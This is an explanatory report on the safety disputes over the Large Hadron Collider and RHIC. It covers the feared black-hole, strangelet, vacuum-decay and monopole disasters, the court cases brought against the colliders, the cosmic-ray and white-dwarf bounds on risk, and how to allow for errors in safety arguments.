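# The Large Hadron Collider safety disputes as a precedent for accepting tiny risks to the whole planet

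## The collider, the feared disasters and the objectors

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a ring-shaped tunnel under the French-Swiss border. Before it started up in 2008, a handful of critics argued that its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists published reviews explaining why they saw no danger, and the critics went to court in the United States and Europe and lost. A similar dispute arose in 1999 over a smaller machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York.

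People now cite the episode in arguments about AI because it is a rare case in which scientists had to defend a project in writing, before it started, against critics who thought it could kill everyone. Johnson's 2009 law-review article on the dispute, *The Black Hole Case*, listed artificially intelligent machines among the technologies that might lead to the next such court case.

### The machine

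CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, built and runs the LHC. It is an intergovernmental body that European states founded in 1954 for basic research in particle physics. At the time of the dispute, it had 20 member states, about 2,500 employees and a yearly budget of roughly $900 million. Nearly 9,000 physicists around the world took part in its experiments.

Magnets steer two beams of particles in opposite directions around a ring 26.7 kilometres long, on average about 100 metres underground. The beams cross at four points, where detectors record what flies out of the collisions. The particles are protons for most of the year, but for about a month they are usually lead nuclei, which physicists call heavy ions. The fear of black holes was mainly about the proton collisions, and the fear of strange matter was mainly about the heavy-ion collisions.

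CERN designed the LHC to accelerate each proton to 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV), so that two would collide with 14 TeV. The collider began regular physics in 2010 at half that collision energy, and the highest it has reached is 13.6 TeV. CERN switched it off on 29 June 2026 to rebuild it as the High-Luminosity LHC, which should start in 2030. The rebuild should raise the collider's luminosity, which governs the rate of collisions, to as much as ten times the original design value.

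By everyday standards, 14 TeV is a tiny amount of energy. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's main safety report, compares it to the energy of two colliding mosquitoes. The collisions are unusual because all this energy is concentrated in a space smaller than an atomic nucleus. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), which Brookhaven commissioned in 1999, similarly argues that if total energy were the right measure of danger, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any accelerator experiment.

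CERN built the LHC mainly to look for the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted as part of their explanation of why other particles have mass. Two of the LHC's detector teams announced its discovery on 4 July 2012. Physicists also hoped to learn what dark matter consists of, to recreate the conditions just after the Big Bang, and to find out whether space has more than three dimensions. Theories with extra dimensions are directly relevant to the safety dispute because they made black holes at the LHC conceivable.

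### Four feared disasters

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. A micro black hole is a hypothetical, extremely small one that a particle collision might create if gravity is stronger at short distances than in standard theory. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC could not make one because the pull between two particles is far too weak. For the less energetic collisions at RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues conservatively estimated that gravity is 10⁻²² times as strong as the nuclear force.

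For the LHC to produce black holes, space would first have to have extra dimensions, too small to notice in daily life, in which gravity becomes strong at LHC energies. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 2001 two separate teams of theorists showed that the LHC could produce black holes under certain assumptions. One of the theorists, Steven Giddings, suggested a rate of about one per second.

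The hole would then have to last. Stephen Hawking argued in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and shrink, the smallest ones fastest, so a micro black hole should vanish almost at once. Nobody has observed this radiation. But Ellis and colleagues also expected a quick end because a hole that forms out of quarks, the constituents of protons, should be able to break up into the same kinds of particle. A micro black hole would be stable only if both arguments were wrong.

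Finally, the hole would have to stay inside the Earth and grow fast enough to be dangerous. Atoms are almost entirely empty space, so a hole much smaller than an atom would drift through solid rock and hardly ever hit anything. Its gravity would be too weak to pull matter in from a distance, so it could grow only by running straight into a quark, an electron or some other particle.

Strangelets are a different sort of object. Ordinary matter consists of two kinds of quark, "up" and "down", together with electrons. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many of the heavier strange quarks. Critics feared that one might convert ordinary matter on contact, grow with each nucleus it absorbed, and end by turning the planet into a very dense ball about a hundred metres across. Jaffe and colleagues broke this down into four requirements, all of which would have to hold:

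- Strange matter in bulk is stable without outside pressure.
- Very small lumps of it survive at least for a while, since a collision could make only small ones.
- A heavy-ion collision can in fact produce such a lump.
- The stable form carries negative electric charge. Atomic nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive strangelet and attract a negative one.

They thought all four unlikely. The case against a negative charge is strong but not conclusive. Nine years later, Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no rigorous proof rules out a negative strangelet that is stable or very long-lived.

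The vacuum bubble is the only one of the four that would destroy more than the Earth. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If the present state is not the one with the lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might push a small region into a lower-energy state. That region would spread outward at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. For a collider to cause this, our vacuum would have to be only temporarily stable, and the collider would have to pack energy densely enough to disturb it. Physicists have discussed the first possibility for decades, and it remains open. On the second, Jaffe and colleagues conceded that theory alone could not give a conclusive answer for RHIC, and they relied on natural collisions instead.

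The last feared disaster involves magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole. In some theories that try to unify the forces of nature, a monopole could make protons and neutrons decay as it passed, releasing energy each time. But those theories give such a monopole a mass of at least 10¹⁵ GeV, around seventy billion times the energy of an LHC collision. A disaster would therefore require a light monopole that the theories do not include, and it would still have to destroy protons and stay in the Earth long enough to destroy a great many. According to CERN's first safety study, in 2003, a monopole would destroy about a microgram of matter before leaving the planet.

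Some critics added a fifth scenario, an explosion of the liquid helium that cools the magnets. This report does not discuss it further because the explosion would have destroyed only an area of Switzerland and France.

### The objectors

Walter Wagner was involved at the start of both disputes. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes him as a retired radiation safety officer. In 1999 he wrote to the magazine asking whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it would not, but added that strangelets were a "speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster implausible, but newspapers took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

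Wagner sued to stop RHIC and failed. He later set up a group that Tan calls Citizens Against The Large Hadron Collider, and in 2008 he and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued in a federal court in Hawaii. They asked the judge to keep the LHC off for four months after CERN released its latest safety documents, and then for as long as it took to show that the machine was reasonably safe by industry standards. They also wanted the US government, which had paid for part of the project, to prepare an environmental impact statement. According to Conflict of Laws' *Jurisdiction to Prevent the End of the World*, their complaint also appealed to the European precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a grave harm is no excuse for failing to guard against it.

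Otto Rössler, of the University of Tübingen, had much stronger scientific credentials, though not in particle physics. He trained in immunology and became a pioneer of chaos theory. He calculated that a micro black hole from the LHC might grow fast enough to end the world slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. Hermann Nicolai, a gravitational physicist who examined the argument at CERN's request, found it invalid and inconsistent. The date has also passed, if one counts from 2015, when the LHC first ran at 13 TeV. The Earth's survival since then is evidence against a five-year disaster, but doesn't rule out a much slower one. In August 2008, a group of Europeans led by Rössler asked the European Court of Human Rights for emergency measures to stop the LHC from starting up.

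A German woman also asked her country's courts to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. The Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), refused to take up her complaint because she had not substantiated it. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as saying she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...". Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, asked for less than any other objector. He wanted CERN to raise the energy in small steps and watch what happened.

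| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | *Scientific American* prints Wagner's letter and Wilczek's reply |
| 28 September 1999 | Brookhaven's four physicists finish their report on RHIC |
| 2001 | Theorists show that the LHC might make micro black holes |
| 2003 | CERN publishes its first safety study of the LHC |
| 21 March 2008 | Wagner and Sancho sue in Hawaii |
| 20 June 2008 | CERN publishes its second safety report |
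| 29 August 2008 | The European Court of Human Rights refuses emergency measures, in an e-mail without reasons |
| 10 September 2008 | The first beams circulate; nine days later an electrical fault damages the machine and delays it by 14 months |
| 26 September 2008 | The Hawaii court dismisses the American case |
| November 2009 | The LHC produces its first proton collisions |
| 18 February 2010 | The Bundesverfassungsgericht rejects the German complaint |
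| 24 August 2010 | A US appeals court rules against Wagner |
| January 2011 | The Administrative Court of Cologne rejects a further German case |
| October 2012 | The Higher Administrative Court of North Rhine-Westphalia rejects the appeal, the last German ruling |

### Three questions in one dispute

People in the dispute often failed to address each other's points because they were answering different questions: how probable the disaster is, what probability would be too high, and who may decide.

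Only the first question, how likely a disaster is, belongs to physics, and people could get even that badly wrong. Wagner told an American television interviewer that the chance was 50%, since the disaster would either happen or not. The Brookhaven report treats the second question, what probability is acceptable, as separate. It declines to set a limit or to weigh the probability against the severity of the outcome, yet it states that there was no reason to delay RHIC. That recommendation assumes some limit, stated or not. As for who may decide, the judge in Hawaii remarked, while dismissing the case, that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists". Johnson took this as a sign that she had treated the complaint seriously, but it did not give the plaintiffs a forum.

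One way to connect a probability with its stakes is to calculate expected deaths, which means multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive:

1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8 expected deaths

The experiment will almost certainly kill nobody, but on this measure it is as bad as one that is sure to kill eight people, which few laboratories would get permission to run. The figure of eight leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

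The probability in such a sum is often an upper bound rather than an estimate, a figure that someone has argued the true probability does not exceed. For the vacuum bubble, the bound comes from cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that cosmic rays had already caused about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. None had set off a collapse of the vacuum. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over its lifetime, so Jaffe and colleagues divided that number by 10⁴⁷ and bounded the probability of disaster at 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

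The true probability may well be zero. The size of the bound depends on how many natural collisions astronomers know of. If they knew of only 10²⁰, the same division would give two in a billion, though the physics and the danger would be unchanged. Multiplied by eight billion people, that weaker bound gives 16 expected deaths, and a reader could easily mistake this upper limit for a forecast. The bound also requires natural collisions to resemble the artificial ones closely enough. Jaffe and colleagues admitted that a determined sceptic can always deny this, and that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

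## Bounding the probability of disaster from natural collisions

Cosmic rays have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. According to the cosmic-ray argument, a collider is safe because nature has long produced equally energetic collisions without visible disaster. To get an upper bound on the probability of disaster from this argument, physicists have to work out which cosmic rays match the collider, count them, and check that anything dangerous they made would have done its damage where astronomers could see it. That check is easy for vacuum bubbles but hard for black holes and strangelets, and most of the physics in the safety reports goes into checking those two cases.

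### Matching and counting the collisions

Two protons in the LHC meet head-on with equal and opposite momentum, so all their energy can go into making new particles. A cosmic ray usually hits a proton that is standing still. Because momentum is conserved, the debris has to keep flying forward, and most of the energy goes into that motion. The useful part is the energy that an observer travelling along with the debris would measure. Physicists call it the centre-of-mass energy and write it √s. If a cosmic ray of energy E strikes a proton of mass m at rest, then to a very good approximation

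E = s / 2m

For the LHC, √s is 14 TeV, or 14,000 GeV, and the mass of a proton corresponds to about 0.94 GeV:

E = 14,000² / (2 × 0.94) ≈ 10⁸ GeV = 10¹⁷ electronvolts (eV)

A cosmic ray therefore needs about 7,000 times the energy of an LHC collision to have the same effect. Such rays are common, and the most energetic on record reach about 10²⁰ eV, which corresponds to a collider of several hundred TeV.

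Ellis and colleagues estimated the number of natural collisions for CERN's 2008 report. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays above 10¹⁷ eV hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second, or one per square kilometre every half-hour. Multiplying this rate by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned life, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹. The counts are lower if the rays are heavy nuclei, because the protons and neutrons in a nucleus share its energy. For iron, which has 56 of them, the counts fall roughly 56-fold.

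Now suppose that every collision has the same small probability p of causing a disaster. The chance that N collisions pass without one is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᴺᵖ. If Np were larger than 3, this chance would be below 5%. After N harmless collisions one can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that p is less than 3/N. A collider that adds n collisions has a total probability of disaster of at most 3n/N. With both large detectors and the Earth's record alone:

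3 × (2 × 10¹⁷) / (3 × 10²²) = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The Earth's record limits the probability of disaster to one in 50,000, which is surprisingly weak. The Sun's record improves the limit to about two in a billion, and the record of all stars improves it to less than 10⁻³⁰. Ellis and colleagues gave the counts behind these limits but did not convert them into probabilities. The Earth's record is also weakened by an observation selection effect, discussed in the next section, because nobody would be here to count if the planet had been destroyed.

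For the vacuum bubble, this argument is enough, because a bubble would spread at the speed of light however fast the colliding particles had been moving. But the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for RHIC assumes that iron nuclei are a fair substitute for the gold nuclei used there. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron among cosmic rays, and a collision requires two of them. Jaffe and colleagues therefore also gave a bound for gold of 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is ten billion times weaker but still extremely small. For protons the margin is even larger, since Hut and Rees found that collisions of more than 10⁸ TeV, millions of times the LHC's energy, have often occurred in nature.

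Magnetic monopoles would lose energy in matter about 100 times faster than an ordinary charged particle, so the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made. Those monopoles would have had billions of years to do harm.

### The gap in the argument for black holes

A black hole that formed in the LHC could end up almost at rest. A black hole made by a cosmic ray in the atmosphere would keep the cosmic ray's momentum and cross the Earth at nearly the speed of light. If it passed through without doing harm, we could learn nothing from the Earth's survival about a black hole that stays inside the planet.

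Electric charge would close this gap, because matter slows any charged particle in a well-understood way. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, calculated that the Earth would stop black holes with a single unit of charge up to a mass of about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop ones with masses well over 100 TeV. Most micro black holes should start out charged, since they would form from charged quarks. But in theory they could lose this charge through the Schwinger mechanism. The intense electric field around the hole should create pairs of particles out of empty space, and one member of each pair would help to cancel the charge.

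A neutral black hole would interact with matter only through gravity, so even the Sun would not stop it. Giddings and Mangano roughly estimate that it would hit about one particle while passing through the whole Earth.

To be dangerous, a black hole would therefore have to shed its charge without giving off Hawking radiation, which would make it vanish, even though the two processes rest on very similar quantum principles. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which this happens, but they could not strictly rule it out, so they assumed it and worked out what would follow.

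Most black holes made at the LHC would leave the planet too. The quarks inside two colliding protons rarely carry exactly balanced momentum, and a small imbalance is enough to throw a hole out faster than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. As another concession, Giddings and Mangano assumed that a few would be slow enough to remain.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

White dwarfs and neutron stars can replace the Earth in the argument because they are dense enough to capture a fast neutral black hole. A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in about the volume of the Earth. A neutron star is denser still. At the Earth's density, a neutral black hole would typically travel about three million kilometres before it slowed down. In the core of a white dwarf the distance is 1.5 kilometres, and in a neutron star it is less than a tenth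 of a millimetre.

The margin for error with white dwarfs is smaller than these figures suggest, because a black hole has to slow down a great deal before the star's gravity can hold it. In the fuller calculation, a white dwarf as heavy as the Sun stops the heaviest LHC-type black holes if spacetime has five or six dimensions. With seven dimensions, the star must be about 10% heavier.

A trapped hole would at first grow by swallowing the occasional nucleus that came close enough for the hole's gravity to overcome the electric forces holding the nucleus in place. Once its reach exceeded the size of an atom, it would draw in the surrounding material continuously. Giddings and Mangano chose the assumptions that gave the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest growth in the stars. For example, they treated the Earth's interior as a fluid, with no stiffness to slow its flow into the hole.

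The result depends mainly on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, higher-dimensional form to the weak form we know. The larger this radius, the longer the stronger gravity speeds up a black hole's growth. If the radius is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole would take longer to become dangerous inside the Earth than the Sun will keep shining. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. At least one of these arguments applies to every possible radius, and both apply between 15 and 200 ångströms.

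| Dimensions, including time | Minimum time for dangerous growth in the Earth | Maximum time for destroying a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (most extreme case) | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 to 11 | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

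The argument works only if cosmic rays make such black holes on white dwarfs. Strong magnetic fields would reduce the rays' energy before they reached the surface, so the argument can use only weakly magnetic stars. Giddings and Mangano then assumed the worst case for the rays' composition, that all are iron nuclei. A suitable star would still have trapped more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. They listed eight such stars, with ages from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. One, WD1236-495, has 1.1 times the mass of the Sun and is at least about a billion years old.

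The evidence from neutron stars is weaker. All known neutron stars have strong magnetic fields, so Giddings and Mangano considered pairs in which an ordinary star orbits a neutron star. A cosmic ray could strike the ordinary star and make a neutral black hole, which would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. This reasoning fails if nearly all the most energetic cosmic rays are heavy nuclei. But the wider safety argument relies on neutron stars only if there are eight or more dimensions, and in that case a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to do harm anyway.

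Most of the growth calculation does not depend on unknown physics, because a black hole can grow large only by pulling in matter from distances much greater than its own size, where the ordinary laws apply. The calculation of how a star stops a black hole is more sensitive to unknown physics, because it depends on how the hole scatters and absorbs particles at very short range.

Hawking radiation provides a separate argument for safety. If it exists, a micro black hole should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, and the evidence from stars is not needed. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that Hawking's original derivation relies on assumptions that apparently do not hold, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. A disaster would require these derivations, the more general quantum argument for decay and the astronomical evidence all to fail. *Probing the Improbable* (2008)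 cites Giddings and Mangano's paper as a good example of bounding a risk with several arguments instead of one, but notes that the paper never gives a probability of disaster. The paper concludes that there is "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* is more critical of how physicists got here. As new theory undermined one reason for thinking colliders safe, they replaced it with another. That history is a reason to be cautious about the latest argument, too. But the white-dwarf argument was designed to hold even if black holes do not emit Hawking radiation, which is the usual reason for confidence.

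### Plaga's objection

Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that radiate at full strength and vanish, and black holes that do not radiate at all. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) proposed an intermediate case, based on a published theory in which a black hole radiates very weakly when small and more strongly as it grows.

In Plaga's worked example, a hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. By then its radiation is intense enough to hold back infalling matter, so the hole stops growing and turns about half a kilogram of matter into radiation every second. Its power is 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior, and Plaga compared it to a major thermonuclear explosion every second. Inside a white dwarf, the same hole would add only about a ten-thousandth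 to the heat the star already gives off, so old white dwarfs would be no evidence against such holes.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, replied that he had used a formula where it does not apply. The power of Hawking radiation depends on the radius of the hole and falls as the radius grows:

power ∝ 1 / radius²

Plaga's hole has a radius of about 10⁻⁵ centimetres, for which the formula gives about a tenth of a microwatt. He calculated the power from the hole's mass instead, using the relation between mass and radius for ordinary black holes in four dimensions. An ordinary one-kilogram hole would be about 10²⁰ times smaller than his and so radiate far more intensely. The mistake, according to Giddings and Mangano, inflated the power by a factor of 10²³. It also contradicted his premise that the radiation is weaker than usual.

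If they are right, the example fails. A hole that radiates a tenth of a microwatt cannot heat the planet or hold back infalling matter, so it would behave like the non-radiating holes that white dwarfs already rule out. Plaga responded by adding an appendix and maintained that the two sides differed only in their initial assumptions. But the hole's size and power both come from his own scenario, and the reply shows that the two are inconsistent.

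Plaga also raised a simpler objection, which the reply does not address. Giddings and Mangano assumed that the lightest possible black hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong, because their equations are unreliable below that. He pointed out that lighter holes might still form. They might interact so weakly that they pass through white dwarfs, as heavier ones pass through ordinary stars. Such a hole would presumably also be slow to swallow its first particles in the Earth, but nobody can calculate how slow. This limits the white-dwarf argument, so the case for safety from these lighter holes depends more on the expectation that they decay.

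### Strangelets, the Moon and supernovae

To bound the risk from strangelets, physicists needed a place where heavy nuclei collide naturally. The Earth is a poor choice because cosmic rays hit the light nuclei of the atmosphere first. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its soil contains iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about 10²⁸ sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there in five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

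The speed of the products causes trouble here as well. A strangelet from a cosmic-ray collision would move fast relative to the lunar soil, and strangelets would be fragile, like nuclei. Most would break up before they came to rest. Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that only about one strangelet in a million survives. They then divided RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by what was left of the Moon's record. The answer depends heavily on which lunar collisions one accepts as comparable:

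| Lunar collisions accepted as comparable | Number in five billion years | Upper bound for RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1, which is no limit |

Jaffe and colleagues preferred the strongest bound because they considered iron heavy enough to stand in for gold and expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies. Both are theoretical judgements. If natural collisions must match RHIC's conditions exactly, the Moon's survival provides no bound.

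Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, doubted the evidence from the Moon's survival for a related reason. If collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the centre of the collision, those made in RHIC would be almost motionless in the laboratory and could survive. Those made on the Moon would all be moving at nearly the speed of light and would almost certainly be smashed. Jaffe and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic, but agreed that it would make the Moon useless as evidence.

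Dar and colleagues looked instead for natural collisions that resemble a collider, in which two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet head-on in space. Such encounters are rare, but space is large. Their argument runs as follows:

- They let p be the probability that one gold-gold collision makes a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, cosmic rays would have left about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
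- The gas that forms a star like the Sun originally fills about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so each star would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
- A strangelet would convert its star into strange matter, and the released energy would look like a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.
- Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Dar and colleagues allowed at most half as many again from strangelets, which requires p to be less than 10⁻¹⁹.

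They also considered stars that convert too slowly to explode. Such stars would glow, and requiring that they not outshine all the normal stars in a galaxy gives the same limit on p. The limit is a hundred times weaker on the most pessimistic assumption about how slowly a star converts.

RHIC was to make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, and Dar and colleagues concluded that it would be "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". This wording is misleading, because the bound allows an average of one disaster in 500 million years, and that disaster could come in any year. Over the ten years that Jaffe and colleagues took as RHIC's lifetime, a limit of 10⁻¹⁹ per collision limits the total probability of disaster to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. The calculation doesn't settle whether that is low enough, a question that *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises about this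 debate.

Jaffe and colleagues thought the figure far too cautious. If iron can stand in for gold and lower energies count, they wrote, the same argument gives a bound of less than 10⁻²¹. But they also described how the argument could fail, and thanked Walter Wagner, among others, for correspondence on the subject. A strangelet might live longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. One from RHIC could then come to rest and start growing, while those in space would decay before any star swept them up. The limit from the Moon does not have this weakness, because a strangelet made there would have matter around it at once. Both limits would fail only if strangelets were short-lived and formed only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues found this highly contrived, but conceded that "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

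In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) identified several ways, some of them new, that strangelets might evade the limits. He noted that none of these affects the theoretical reasons for doubting that dangerous strangelets exist or that RHIC could make them.

Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on those reasons. A strangelet is cold and tightly packed, while a heavy-ion collision is extremely hot, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. They extrapolated from how often collisions form ordinary small nuclei and estimated that a negatively charged strangelet with the mass of 20 protons would appear once in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. By that estimate, the probability that RHIC would make one in its lifetime is 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This figure depends on their model being right, whereas the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ requires no assumption about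 how strangelets form, apart from the speeds at which they emerge.

### CERN's conclusion in 2008

The supernova argument is much weaker for the LHC. Its lead nuclei were to collide at about 30 times RHIC's energy, and cosmic rays become scarce at such energies. Dar and colleagues calculated that the safety margin would shrink by a factor of 53,000. This raises the bound from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to about one in a thousand for ten years of operation, which is too high to be reassuring. They suggested improving the astronomical limits or relying more on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. Accepting evidence from iron collisions in place of lead collisions, for instance, would improve the margin by a factor of about 10¹¹.

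Ellis and colleagues relied on theory, which by 2008 they could check against eight years of RHIC results. The particles from RHIC's collisions matched what a furnace at 1.6 trillion degrees would emit. The surplus of matter over antimatter, which a strangelet needs to form, was more thinly spread than in earlier machines, and they expected it to be thinner still at the LHC. From this they calculated a probability of 10⁻¹³ that collisions would produce even one ordinary nucleus of ten protons and neutrons during the LHC's whole programme. A strangelet of that size should be harder to make. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported the assumptions behind the Moon argument.

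A direct search at RHIC had found no strangelets, but it could show only that fewer than one central collision in a million produces one. With billions of collisions to come, that limit would have been useless on its own.

CERN's first study, in 2003, had found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC. Ellis and colleagues confirmed this for all four disasters. On black holes, they adopted Giddings and Mangano's result that either the survival of dense stars rules out stable neutral holes, or the holes would grow too slowly to matter within the life of the solar system. They gave no overall probability of disaster. Their arguments vary in strength, and counting natural collisions is enough by itself only for the vacuum bubble.

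### What the collider's own results have added

Since 2010 physicists have been able to test some of these arguments at the LHC itself. A micro black hole that decayed at once would produce a spray of many energetic particles. The teams of the two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, have looked for such sprays and found no sign of black holes. In 2018 the CMS team ruled out holes lighter than about 10 TeV in some of the models it tested. But these searches cover only holes that decay at once, which are harmless. A stable neutral hole would leave the detector unseen, and physicists would notice only missing momentum.

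Searches for missing momentum also test whether gravity becomes strong at LHC energies. If large extra dimensions exist, some collisions should send energy into them. The ATLAS team reported in 2021 that it had seen no excess of such events. In the standard models with two to six extra dimensions, this result means that gravity could become strong only above roughly 6 to 11 TeV, depending on the number of dimensions. Giddings and Mangano had taken 4.7 TeV as the highest value relevant to the LHC. They also assumed that the lightest black hole has at least three times the mass at which gravity becomes strong. On that assumption, making one would now take at least about 18 TeV, which is more than the LHC can supply. This reasoning does not cover the lighter black holes that Plaga raised, or some theories with strongly curved extra dimensions.

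Ellis and colleagues had said the LHC would provide an early test of the argument that heavy-ion collisions are so hot that strangelets are unlikely to form. ALICE, the LHC's heavy-ion detector, provided that test. Its team measured nuclei up to helium and found that each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus roughly 300 times rarer, almost the same factor the 2008 calculation had used. The ALICE team also looked for a hypothetical particle of six quarks, two of them strange, and did not find it.

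These results are more informative than the LHC's record of running without a disaster. Suppose a machine has made n collisions without a disaster and is about to make n more. The 3/N rule limits the probability of disaster to 3/n per collision, which gives a limit of 3 for the next n collisions. That limit is useless, because a probability can never exceed 1. A clean record therefore gives almost no statistical assurance about another run of the same length, and the High-Luminosity LHC should make many more collisions than the LHC has made so far. The assurance comes from the enormous number of natural collisions and from tests of the theory.

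Some disasters would also be too slow to have shown up yet. By Giddings and Mangano's fastest estimate for six dimensions, a black hole made at the collider in 2010 would take tens of thousands of years to become dangerous, and only the survival of old white dwarfs can rule out that danger.

A more powerful collider would require repeating the whole calculation. Physicists have proposed one with a collision energy of 100 TeV. By the formula E = s/2m, a cosmic ray needs about 5 × 10¹⁸ eV to match it, and such rays are some 2,600 times rarer than those that match the LHC. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for this machine, with additional astronomical sources of black holes and a better method for calculating how many the Earth would trap. They excluded stable black holes that carry an electric charge.

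## Allowing for mistakes in the safety argument

Every bound in the previous section depends on an argument that could contain mistakes. In October 2008, while engineers were repairing the damaged LHC, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released *Probing the Improbable*. They argued that when a safety report gives a very low probability of disaster, the chance that the report is wrong may matter more than the probability it gives.

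### The formula

Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The terms are:

- P(X), the overall probability of disaster, which is what a decision-maker needs to know.
- P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only this figure.
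- P(A), the chance that the argument is sound, and P(not A), the chance that it is not. The second of these is the argument error.
- P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound. This is usually well below 1, since people can make mistakes in defending a harmless machine.

Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster:

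P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. It would hardly change if better physics lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion. Even a proof that the disaster is impossible would make little difference, because the proof might be wrong too. But if the report had put the risk at 10%, the correction would be too small to notice.

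If a safety argument puts a risk at one in a billion, a mistake in the argument probably means the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, a mistake could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than stated.

### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields:

| What researchers counted | Rate |
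|---|---|
| Retracted papers in a large medical database | 6 in 100,000 |
| The same, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones (an estimate) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Wrong doses when hospitals give drugs | 1–2% |
| Flawed statistical results in samples from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
| Errors in audits of working spreadsheets | about 88% |

None of these rates comes from physics safety reports. The retraction rate understates the problem because many flawed papers are never retracted, and the 11% figure overstates it because most of those flaws were slips in rounding or copying. The three researchers judged from the hospital data that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation was not unreasonable. That figure is a guess, but a guess many orders of magnitude lower would be hard to defend.

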